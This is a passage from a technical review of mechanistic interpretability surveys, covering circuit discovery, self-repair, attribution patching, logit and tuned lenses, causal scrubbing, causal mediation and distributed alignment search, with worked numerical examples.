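| Attention | Copy suppression heads | Lower the logit of a token from the text if the model is already confidently predicting it |
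| Attention | Successor heads | Raise the next item in a series, such as Tuesday after Monday |
| Attention | Attention sinks | Attend to the first token and add almost nothing, perhaps because the head's function doesn't apply |
| Feedforward | N-gram neurons | Fire on particular short sequences of tokens, mostly in early layers |
| Feedforward | Token frequency neurons | Shift the prediction towards or away from common tokens |
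| Whole model | Greater-than circuit | After "The war lasted from the year 1814 to the year 18", favours numbers above 14 |

The best-known circuit spanning a whole model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". At the second "John", duplicate token heads and an induction mechanism signal that this name has already occurred. "S-inhibition" heads at the end of the sentence read this signal and output which name is repeated and where it first appeared. This changes the queries of the "name mover" heads in later layers, which would otherwise copy either name, so that they attend less to John and mostly copy Mary.

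The circuit also contains "negative" name mover heads, which lower the logit for the right answer, Mary. These are copy suppression heads. In ordinary text they stop the model from repeating words too readily, for instance from completing "All's fair in love and" with "love". Their effect looks like a defect if one studies only this task.

Factual recall involves feedforward blocks as well as attention. In the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of", early heads gather the parts of the name at its last token, and feedforward blocks there add information about the person. Other heads carry the relation, "plays the sport of", to the end of the prompt. Later heads extract the answer from the residual stream at the name. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution to study this last step and found three kinds of heads. Some promote facts about the person whatever the question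 is, some promote a category of answers, such as sports, whoever the person is, and some depend on both. The model answers "basketball" because all three kinds promote it.

Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that accurately locating where a model stores a belief does not always lead to better edits, and that edits in quite different parts of a model can work about equally well. So this account of recall may be right and still not help much with changing what a model believes.

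The catalogue's names for attention heads, such as "successor head", often describe only one of the things a head does. Researchers who examined the ten leading features of each head in GPT-2 Small concluded that only about 10% of the heads do a single job.

### Three limits of circuit analysis

Ferrando and colleagues list three shortcomings of circuit analysis based on interventions. Designing the task and the contrasting prompts for patching takes a lot of work. Someone who knows the domain then has to inspect the scores and decide which components form the circuit. Components later in the model may also react to an intervention, which makes its result hard to interpret.

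Self-repair is the clearest case of such a reaction. Wang and colleagues had noticed it in the IOI circuit, where removing important heads did less damage than expected. Copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that the model is confidently predicting, explains part of this. If researchers remove the head responsible for the prediction, the suppression also stops, so the logit falls less than it otherwise would.

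Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They replaced the output of individual attention heads with the same head's output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If the replacement removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the original effect, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

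They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation alone. The Paris example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model divides the stream by its root mean square, which is 3.16 for (2, 4). The logit difference is then 8/3.16 = 2.53. If the divisor stayed the same, removing the feedforward block would lower the difference by 6/3.16 = 1.90. But the removal changes the stream to (3, 1), whose root mean square is only 2.24. The difference becomes 2/2.24 = 0.89, a drop of 1.64. Normalisation has therefore repaired 0.26, although no other component has changed its output.

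*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to distinguish self-repair from erasure. In erasure, a later component always subtracts what an earlier one writes. In self-repair, the later component supplies the earlier one's signal only when that signal is missing. Patching the earlier component shows no effect in either case, so a patching score near zero is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

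### From exhaustive search to gradients

Conmy and colleagues tried to automate the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and removing those that have little effect. It recovered most of the circuits researchers had found by hand. It needs about one forward pass (one run of the model) per edge. Researchers must still work out what the remaining components do, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out.

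GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads and feedforward blocks. Finer units are much more numerous. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B for one 1,024-token prompt.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together. A gradient describes how fast the output metric $L$ changes as an activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. EAP multiplies each gradient by the change that patching would have made:

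$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ is the edge's activation on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ is its activation on the contrasting prompt. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested EAP on three tasks with known circuits, and EAP recovered two of the circuits better than ACDC did. But on the one task where they compared EAP's scores with real patching effects, the match was poor ($R^2$ = 0.27). EAP seems useful for ranking edges even when it gets the size of their effects wrong. Syed and colleagues suggested running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

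The known circuits are a doubtful standard because they may be wrong. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead corrupted every edge outside a circuit and checked whether the model still behaved as before. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, the circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP) reproduced none of the behaviour, even with hundreds of edges.

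Hanna and colleagues attribute such failures to gradients that are near zero at the original prompt, even though the metric changes closer to the other prompt. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Five blends were enough, so it takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from real patching scores exceeded 0.8.

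Kramár and colleagues studied how gradients can miss important components altogether. These false negatives are more serious than false positives, because researchers can patch the top candidates to check them but can't check everything else. They describe two causes:

- **Saturated attention.** Suppose a token gets 99.9% of a head's attention, and patching would lower its score before the softmax by 10. The gradient predicts that its share will fall by about one percentage point. It actually falls to about 4%.
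- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.01.

Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the results. In their tests, it found the important components with less compute than the alternatives, but they don't guarantee that it finds all of them.

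Later work suggests that recomputing the attention weights solves only part of the problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from non-linear behaviour downstream of the patched component. Correcting only for curvature at the component made the estimates worse. They calculate the leading error term for the whole network, which takes one additional backward pass, and use its size relative to the original estimate to flag scores that need correcting. A five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the usual procedure is still to rank edges with a score that takes little compute and confirm the best ones by patching.

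### The case for including input attribution

The primer gives several pages to input attribution, which estimates how much each input token contributed to a prediction. Räuker and colleagues left such methods out of their survey, and Bereska and Gavves assign them to a separate paradigm. Separating them makes sense because they may give the same result for models that use different mechanisms. For the Dursley sentence, an attribution method might highlight the earlier "urs" both in a model with an induction circuit and in a one-layer model that relies on stored statistics.

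Because the primer covers input attribution, readers can see where the gradient methods came from. Hanna and colleagues note that EAP's formula is essentially identical to an older one for scoring input tokens, and they took integrated gradients, the "IG" in EAP-IG, from the same literature. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) also borrows from it, replacing the gradients in attribution patching with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network while keeping its total constant. For the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Large on IOI, this raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956 with the same number of passes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) tests a single correction on both circuits and input tokens. A review that leaves out input attribution makes these methods look like inventions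 of MI and omits what researchers already knew about their faults.

Ferrando and colleagues report considerable faults in popular attribution methods, which often disagree with one another and in some cases hardly respond when researchers change the model. They also cite a proof that integrated gradients can be unreliable for predicting how a model would behave if its input were different. A few pages later they present EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, as an improvement in faithfulness, without connecting it to the proof. EAP-IG is meant to predict the effect of a change, so the proof is a reason to confirm its highest-scoring edges by patching.

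## Rai and colleagues: a practical guide for beginners

Rai and colleagues organise their review by research task, because newcomers more often start with a question than a technique. They might ask whether a model recognises French or how it finds the capital of a country. For each kind of question, the review gives a sequence of steps, the techniques that suit each step, and their strengths and weaknesses. Ferrando and colleagues organise their primer by technique, which suits readers who already know what they want to look up. Rai and colleagues published their review in July 2024 and were still revising it in October 2025. The *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, given at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, also followed a beginner's roadmap.

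| Study | Typical question | Steps before the final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted feature study | Does this activation represent French text? | State a hypothesis, then verify it |
| Open-ended feature study | What does this activation represent? | Observe, then explain |
| Circuit study | How does the model perform this task? | Choose a behaviour and dataset, define the graph, localise, interpret |
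| Universality study | Do other models or tasks share this feature or circuit? | Set the scope, choose what to vary, run feature or circuit studies |

### Looking for features

Targeted studies usually use a probe. Rai and colleagues give the example of Gurnee and colleagues, who searched for 100 chosen features in seven language models. To learn whether a feedforward block represents French text, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on passages labelled as French or not French and recorded the block's activations, combining those for all of a passage's tokens into one vector. They then trained a probe on some of the passages and narrowed it to a few neurons in rounds, each time keeping the neurons with the largest coefficients and retraining on those alone.

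They tested the probe on the remaining passages. Precision is the share of passages the probe labels French that are in fact French, and recall is the share of the French passages that it finds. High precision with low recall may mean the neurons represent something narrower, such as French nouns. Since a probe cannot show that the model uses the information, some researchers also change the feature's value while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

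Patchscope is an alternative that needs no training. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation at the end of "Amazon's former CEO" represents Jeff Bezos. They give the model a second prompt, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replace the activation at the question mark with the one from the first prompt. If the model continues with "Jeff Bezos", the activation contained the name. The researcher has to find a prompt that draws out the information, which is hard for abstract features such as grammatical ones.

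Targeted studies can find only what researchers thought to look for. In an open-ended study, researchers collect observations about a neuron or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, and then a person or a language model proposes an explanation. For example, one neuron in a one-layer model fired on text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Its output raised the logits of random-looking strings in mixed case and lowered those of common English words. Base64 text usually continues with more base64, so both observations support labeling it a base64 neuron.

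The researchers who found this neuron told their raters to call a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. This test doesn't cover what the neuron does when it fires weakly. Neuronpedia, an open platform that displays such observations for many models, groups example texts by how strongly they activate a feature, so users can check the weaker activations too. They can also enter their own text to test a guess about what activates the feature.

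Language models can also write the explanations of features. Another model then predicts from the explanation alone where the feature will fire, and the explanation's score is how well those predictions match the real activations. This makes it practical to label thousands of features, but Rai and colleagues warn that people who see a machine's explanation first may rely on it too much.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

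The tokens that an activation favours are one of the most useful observations. A model normally applies its output matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer $l$, as if the model stopped there:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i^l)\,W_U$$

The logit lens is based on the idea that each layer refines a prediction of the next token. If the top tokens after some layer are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", the activation probably represents breakfast. Researchers can also apply the lens to the output of a single attention head or feedforward block, much as in direct logit attribution.

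The logit lens works poorly on some models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of BLOOM's earlier layers, the top token is often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. This is probably because $W_U$ is trained to decode the final layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information in different directions.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose $W_U$ takes the logit for "Paris" from the first coordinate and the logit for "Rome" from the second. An early layer stores its evidence for Paris in the second coordinate, as (0, 3), and later layers move it to the first. Without normalisation, the logit lens at the early layer gives Rome a logit of 3 and Paris a logit of 0, although the layer contains evidence for Paris.

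Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct this. They train a linear translator $T^l$ that converts the activation into the final layer's format before the lens reads it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_i^l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(T^l(h_i^l)\big)\,W_U$$

In the example, the translator would swap the coordinates and give (3, 0), which $W_U$ maps to Paris. Training brings the translator's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. Din and colleagues use a similar translator but train it to match the final activation instead.

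A trained translator shares this weakness with probes. Both lenses also miss features that don't correspond to candidate next tokens. When a model completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food", it may well represent that "nourriture" is French, but Rai and colleagues think the lens would be unlikely to show it.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene. Rai and colleagues explain activation patching with three runs:

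1. In the clean run, the model gets "The capital city of France is" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves the activations of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, it gets "The capital city of Italy is" and predicts "Rome". The researcher saves these activations too.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats one of the first two runs but gives one component its activation from the other.

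Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for it.

Take the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome as the measure, and suppose it is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Restoring one attention head in the corrupted run raises it to +2. The head has recovered

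$$\frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%$$

of the gap. Removing the same head from the clean run lowers the difference only to +3, a loss of

$$\frac{4-3}{4-(-4)} = \frac{1}{8} = 12.5\%$$

The head is therefore largely sufficient but hardly necessary. If its output added a fixed amount to the logit difference, both patches would have moved the difference equally. They moved it by 6 and 1, so later components must respond differently in the two runs. For example, two heads might each copy the country to the end of the prompt, and later layers might raise the logit for Paris if either head supplies "France". Restoring one head is then enough, while removing one has little effect because the other still supplies "France". If later layers needed both heads, removing either would greatly reduce the logit difference, and restoring only one would achieve little.

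The conclusion about the head also depends on which prompt counts as clean. Putting the head's Italy activation into the France run removes its support for Paris and restores its support for Rome. If Rome is the answer under study, the same patched run shows a recovery of only 12.5%. A claim that a head is sufficient therefore applies to a particular pair of prompts. Patching between these two prompts also reveals little about how the model handles "the capital city of", because both contain those words. A component with the same activation in both runs has no effect when patched, however important it is.

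Rai and colleagues generally recommend the logit difference because it cancels out the effect of components that raise the logits of Paris and Rome equally, perhaps by promoting all capital cities. The probability of Paris is less reliable because it can hide components that lower the logit of the right answer. If Paris already has a probability of 99%, removing such a component can hardly raise it. Another reasonable choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution over next tokens changes.

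Researchers don't have to use an activation from a second prompt. They can replace a component's output in four main ways, which differ in how likely they are to put the model into a state unlike anything it met in training:

| Replacement | New activation | Risk of an abnormal state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | All zeros | High, because zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never output |
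| Noise | The original activation plus random noise | High, because the noise is arbitrary too |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | Lower, but the average may be unlike any real activation |
| Resampling | The component's activation on another input of the same kind | Lowest, because the component really produces this value |

This matters because an abnormal activation can disrupt later layers and make an unimportant component look essential. For example, Engels and colleagues found weekday features arranged in a circle. The average of seven evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre, which represents no day, while resampling gives the model another real day. Even with resampling, a run that combines the activations of a sentence about France with one head's activation from a sentence about Italy may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

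Another problem with patching is that it replaces a whole activation, which usually contains many features. Distributed interchange interventions are more selective. Researchers rotate the activation into new coordinates, replace only the few coordinates they think represent one variable, such as the country, and rotate it back. A related method learns the rotation from pairs of prompts but takes more computation.

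### A circuit study from start to finish

Rai and colleagues use the study by Wang and colleagues on indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John, to show how researchers find a circuit. The primer describes the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

**Choosing a behaviour and a dataset.** Wang and colleagues generated many sentences of this form. A circuit study makes sense only if the model performs the task well, because otherwise there may be no reliable mechanism to find.

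**Defining the graph.** They treated attention heads as nodes, with a separate node for each token position because a head might do different things at different positions. They left out the feedforward blocks, so no later step could show what those blocks contribute. Conmy and colleagues later searched for a circuit for the same task, but they included feedforward blocks and used one node for each component across all positions, so their circuit looks different.

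For the localising step, they used path patching, which patches the connection between two components, to measure how much each head affected the gap between the Mary and John logits. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as important.

**Interpreting.** They then worked out what each head does. Head 9 in layer 9 attended strongly to "Mary", so they guessed that it finds the right name and copies it. Across their sentences, the more the head attended to the right name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Because this correlation does not quite establish copying, they also tested what the head writes if it attends only to a name. They multiplied the residual stream at the name by the head's output-value matrix and applied the logit lens. For name mover heads, including this one, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the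 time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

**Evaluating.** Finally, they checked the circuit for faithfulness, minimality and completeness. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model when everything else is switched off, and minimal if every part of it is needed. To test completeness, they removed the same random parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, then compared their performance. If the full model performs much better, components outside the circuit are probably compensating for the missing parts (self-repair), which an ordinary faithfulness test can miss.

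### Causal scrubbing

The tests of the name mover head were designed for that head, but causal scrubbing, by Chan and colleagues, is a general method for testing a stated hypothesis about a model. The researcher writes the hypothesis as $(G, I, c)$, where $G$ is the model's full computational graph, $I$ is a simpler graph of the computation that $G$ is supposed to perform, and $c$ matches the nodes of $I$ to parts of $G$. The researcher then resamples every activation that, under the hypothesis, can change without affecting the answer. If the model's behaviour changes, something in the hypothesis is wrong.

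Rai and colleagues use two-digit addition as an example. A researcher might hypothesize that only certain components do the addition. They can test this by replacing the activations of all the other components with activations from different problems. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still give the right answers.

The hypothesis can also specify what information a component carries. In the first version of the review, Rai and colleagues describe the replacements as random samples "that follow the same hypothesis", so researchers can also test the components that are supposed to matter. Suppose the hypothesis is that one head carries only the last digit of the first number. While the model solves 47 + 25, the researcher replaces that head's activation with the one from 87 + 31. Both first numbers end in 7, so the answer should still be 72. If it moves towards 112, which is 87 +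 25, the head was also carrying the tens digit.

The test is strict because it covers everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, including things the researcher did not think about. But vague hypotheses pass more easily, so a pass is impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements. A hypothesis that every component matters and is affected by every detail of the input allows no replacements, so it always passes.

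### Comparing models and tasks

Universality studies repeat this work on several models or tasks. To compare features, researchers run the models on the same text and record how strongly each neuron or SAE feature responds to every token. They then correlate these records across models to find each feature's closest match. With thousands of candidates, some will match fairly well by chance, so researchers need a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of correlation to compare their copies of GPT-2.

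Circuits are harder to compare because similar components can be in different places. Rai and colleagues suggest comparing what the components do and counting the roles the models share. Merullo and colleagues made a similar comparison between two tasks, IOI and one about the colours of objects, and found that GPT-2 reuses components such as induction heads. These comparisons depend on how the components are described, so a mistaken label can make different components look alike or hide a real similarity.

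### From the first version to the latest

In 2024, Rai and colleagues defined MI as a "bottom-up approach" that breaks a model into smaller components and simpler computations. Their latest version adopts the broadest technical definition in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the term, which counts any work that seeks to describe a model's internals as MI. They note that researchers who start from the behaviour and those who start from the parts often end up studying the same neurons and representations. The new definition includes probing studies that predate the name MI, and they urge MI researchers to use this work more. The broader definition suits a practical guide, since a beginner with a question about French text has little reason to care whether a probe counts as mechanistic. But it gives up the standard of success in Bereska and Gavves's definition, a complete specification of the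 network's computation.

Rai and colleagues also expanded the workflows after the first version. They added one for universality, and the circuit workflow, which had begun with localisation, now starts with choosing a behaviour and defining the graph. Both choices limit what a study can find. Other additions were the case studies, ways to measure universality, examples of interfaces such as Neuronpedia, a section on benchmarks, and tables comparing the techniques. They also expanded their account of causal scrubbing, which they had kept short in the first version for lack of space.

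The comparison tables are convenient, but beginners should read them with some care. In 2024, Rai and colleagues wrote that edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast gradient-based method, outperforms the automated search ACDC at discovering circuits, but in the latest version they rate EAP as less faithful than ACDC. They list no limitations for its successor, EAP-IG, although Hanna and colleagues found in their own tests that its IOI circuits were less faithful than those built from real patching scores.

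## Mueller and colleagues: a survey built on causal mediation

A circuit study can find only the kinds of component its graph includes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) built a survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, around the choice of component. They released the first version in August 2024, and the journal *Computational Linguistics* published a revised one in March 2026.

Mueller and colleagues complain that most studies invent their own evaluations and share no theory, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method improves on an old one. Researchers also talk about mechanisms without defining which parts of the network they treat as causes. Earlier surveys sorted the field by method, so they could discuss two methods separately even if both are used on attention heads and have trouble with heads that do several jobs. Their survey sorts studies first by mediator, the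 internal variable that a study treats as a cause, and then by how researchers search for it.

### Causes and indirect effects

Their notion of cause comes from the philosopher David Lewis. An event E depends causally on C if E would happen if C did, and would not happen if C didn't. In a network, researchers can also measure how much the output depends on a variable. They intervene, which means setting the variable to a value it would not have taken by itself, and compare the results. The difference is the indirect effect:

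$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the mediator, $z_1$ is its natural value on that input and $z_2$ is the replacement. The measure $m$ can be any number, such as the probability of an answer. Activation patching is one way to carry out the intervention.

Mueller and colleagues ask why a model refuses a request. The model might represent the request as toxic, or it might react to something that often accompanies toxicity, such as a mention of a demographic group. Suppose a model refuses to write insults about an ethnic group with probability 0.9. A researcher finds a "toxicity" variable and sets it to the value it has when a user asks for a birthday poem. The refusal probability falls to 0.3, so the indirect effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. (The subtraction is reversed in a figure in the published survey, which would give −0.6.) If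 the model refuses the poem request itself with probability 0.1, the total effect of changing the whole input is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and changing only the toxicity variable produces three quarters of that effect.

The result shows something a probe could not, that the refusal depends on the variable, at least for this prompt and this replacement. But it does not show that the variable represents toxicity, because the two requests also differ in whether they mention an ethnic group. A better test would take the replacement value from a polite question about the same group's history. If the variable represents toxicity, refusals should still become less likely. If it represents the mention of a group, both its value and the refusal probability should barely change.

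Researchers who set components to zero or to their average, instead of to values from a contrasting prompt, find more of the components that a task needs, but also irrelevant ones. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it might make "is" less likely relative to "are", although studying the neuron would teach us nothing general about how the model handles subject–verb agreement.

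An indirect effect also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derived the quantity that activation patching estimates and found that it includes interactions with other components. Suppose a model is likely to refuse only if it registers both toxicity and a request to write something. Changing either variable lowers the refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and changing both lowers it no further. The two effects add up to 1.2, twice the actual drop. If either variable were enough for a refusal, changing them one at a time would make both look irrelevant. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the measured effects of components in GPT-2's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit can be inflated or hidden in this way, and that the obvious remedies fail in predictable ways.

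Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, had already warned that such methods miss causes that are each sufficient alone, and that when A affects B and B affects C, A may still not affect C. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever the toxicity variable is above 0.5. A head might raise that variable from 0.7 to 0.9, and lowering the variable to 0.1 would stop the refusal, but the head has no effect on whether the model refuses. A graph built from strong individual links can therefore suggest a path that makes no difference to the output.

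### Comparing the mediators

The table compares the main mediators. The last column gives the number of candidates in a model the size of BERT-base, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers in each layer's output for a token. An exhaustive search runs the model about once per candidate for each prompt.

| Mediator | Granularity | Readability | Candidates to search |
|---|---|---|---|
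| Whole layer | Coarse | Poor, because it contains many concepts | 12 |
| Attention head | Medium | Usually poor, because most heads do several jobs | 144 |
| Neuron | Fine | Usually poor, because most are polysemantic | 9,216 |
| Set of neurons | Adjustable | Better if a concept is spread over exactly those neurons | About $2^{9216}$ |
| Subspace (several learned directions) | Adjustable | Good if the researcher has guessed the right variable | Infinitely many |
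| Single learned direction | Fine | Often the best | Infinitely many, unless a method first proposes a list |

The number of possible sets of neurons has 2,775 digits, so nobody can try them all. Layers are the easiest to search, but everything the model computes has to pass through them. If a researcher replaces a layer's entire output with its output on another prompt, the model behaves as if it had received the other prompt. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, and the researcher learns nothing about the layer. Mueller and colleagues recommend layers mainly for narrowing down a search or editing a model.

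Layers, heads and neurons are parts of the model, while learned directions come from a separate tool, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The tool can find concepts that no single neuron represents, but it can also learn something the model doesn't use. The survey's main trade-off is that the mediators that are easiest to read also most need to be checked for faithfulness.

### Searching for a mediator

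If the list of candidate mediators is finite, researchers can measure the indirect effect of each one or use gradients to estimate all the effects. Mueller and colleagues call the gradient estimates "technically not causal" because they are made without changing anything in the network.

Finding directions and subspaces requires some kind of training. In supervised methods, the researcher supplies labels or a hypothesis; a probe needs only labels. To check whether the model uses what the probe found, researchers can erase the concept and see whether the behaviour changes. LEACE erases the concept so that no linear classifier can recover it. Other methods use pairs of contrasting prompts to train a mask that selects the heads or neurons relevant to a task.

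Unsupervised methods, such as SAEs and clustering, need no hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this advantage with the Othello model, in which Li and colleagues looked for representations of black and white discs, and Nanda and colleagues later found that the model represents discs as "mine" and "yours". The example doesn't quite fit, since Nanda and colleagues found the better description with a supervised probe, but it shows how easily a reasonable first guess can be wrong.

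Mueller and colleagues classify SAEs as correlational because SAEs are trained without testing whether later layers use the features. If a feature fires on toxic requests, researchers have reason to suspect it matters for refusals, but they get causal evidence only if changing the feature changes the refusal probability. This is a fair description of what SAE training can establish, and SAEs can still supply candidate features for causal tests.

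### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

An indirect effect measures how much a variable matters. Causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model $H$ and matches its variables to parts of the network $L$. The match is exact if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some part $I$ of the network to a value $i$,

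$$\tau(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

where $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain this with a tiny network that computes "A and B". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

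$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A natural hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. We can test this by running the network on (0, 1) but giving $h_1$ its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. Under the hypothesis, this changes the stored first input to 1, so the output should be "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

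The hypothesis fails because the network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back, the two coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing the first coordinate now turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating these values forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true". The network does implement the algorithm, though not in its individual neurons.

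Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. For the first input, swapping the rotated coordinate gives agreement in all 16 combinations of original and replacement inputs. Swapping the unrotated neuron $h_1$ gives agreement in 15, and a network that always answered "false" would agree in 12. A high IIA is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

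In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns it by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. For each pair of inputs, the researcher's chosen algorithm determines what the answer should be after a swap, and training adjusts the rotation until the network gives that answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher chooses the algorithm, then looks for it in the activations.

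Mueller and colleagues illustrate the search with addition. Suppose a model solves 13 + 8 by adding the ones, adding the tens and carrying a one. If DAS has found the carry variable, switching it off should change the answer from 21 to 11. The researcher needs pairs of sums that differ in whether there is a carry and, ideally, in nothing else. A failed search doesn't show what the model does instead. In the original method, the researcher also has to guess how many coordinates the variable takes up. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that guess with a learned mask and applied the method, called Boundless DAS, to the language model Alpaca.

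Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and outputs true if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. They hypothesised that the network compares each pair separately and then combines the results. DAS found subspaces in the first layer where every swap produced the output they predicted, an IIA of 1.00. The best result from a brute-force search over groups of neurons was 0.60, with chance at about 0.50.

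*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats causal abstraction and mediation analysis as two strands of research. Mueller and colleagues include DAS in their mediation framework as a way of finding mediators, while Geiger and colleagues cite work that makes mediation analysis a special case of causal abstraction. The difference mainly affects what counts as success. A study of indirect effects can end with a list of important components, but causal abstraction requires the researcher to commit to an algorithm.

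### When an effect is not an explanation

A critic could object that knowing exactly which component to change to stop a refusal doesn't mean understanding why the model refuses. Mueller and colleagues agree that finding influential components isn't enough. For them, an explanation is a causal graph of the whole task that specifies what each variable represents and how the variables depend on one another. It should also predict the effects of untried interventions. This answers the objection well, but even a graph that passes its tests can be wrong about what its variables represent.

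In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. Using DAS, they found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained another rotation to test whether this subspace had parts, and it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The supposed entailment variable was therefore a subspace where the model stored both words, such as "taxi" and "car". Splitting the small network's equality variable in the same way worked no better than chance, so that network does seem to represent equality itself.

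DAS can also find structure that did not come from training. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to exploit. The researchers take this experiment as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. But the result in larger networks is also a reason to run the same search on an untrained copy before trusting a finding from a large model.

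### What would make a better mediator

Mueller and colleagues judge mediators by four criteria, and a better mediator is one that improves the trade-off between them. In the refusal example, they would mean:

- **Sparsity:** the explanation uses as little of the network as possible, perhaps a single direction.
- **Generality:** the variable also accounts for refusals of other toxic requests, including unfamiliar kinds.
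- **Selectivity:** changing it affects refusals and little else.
- **Faithfulness:** the explanation matches what the full model does.

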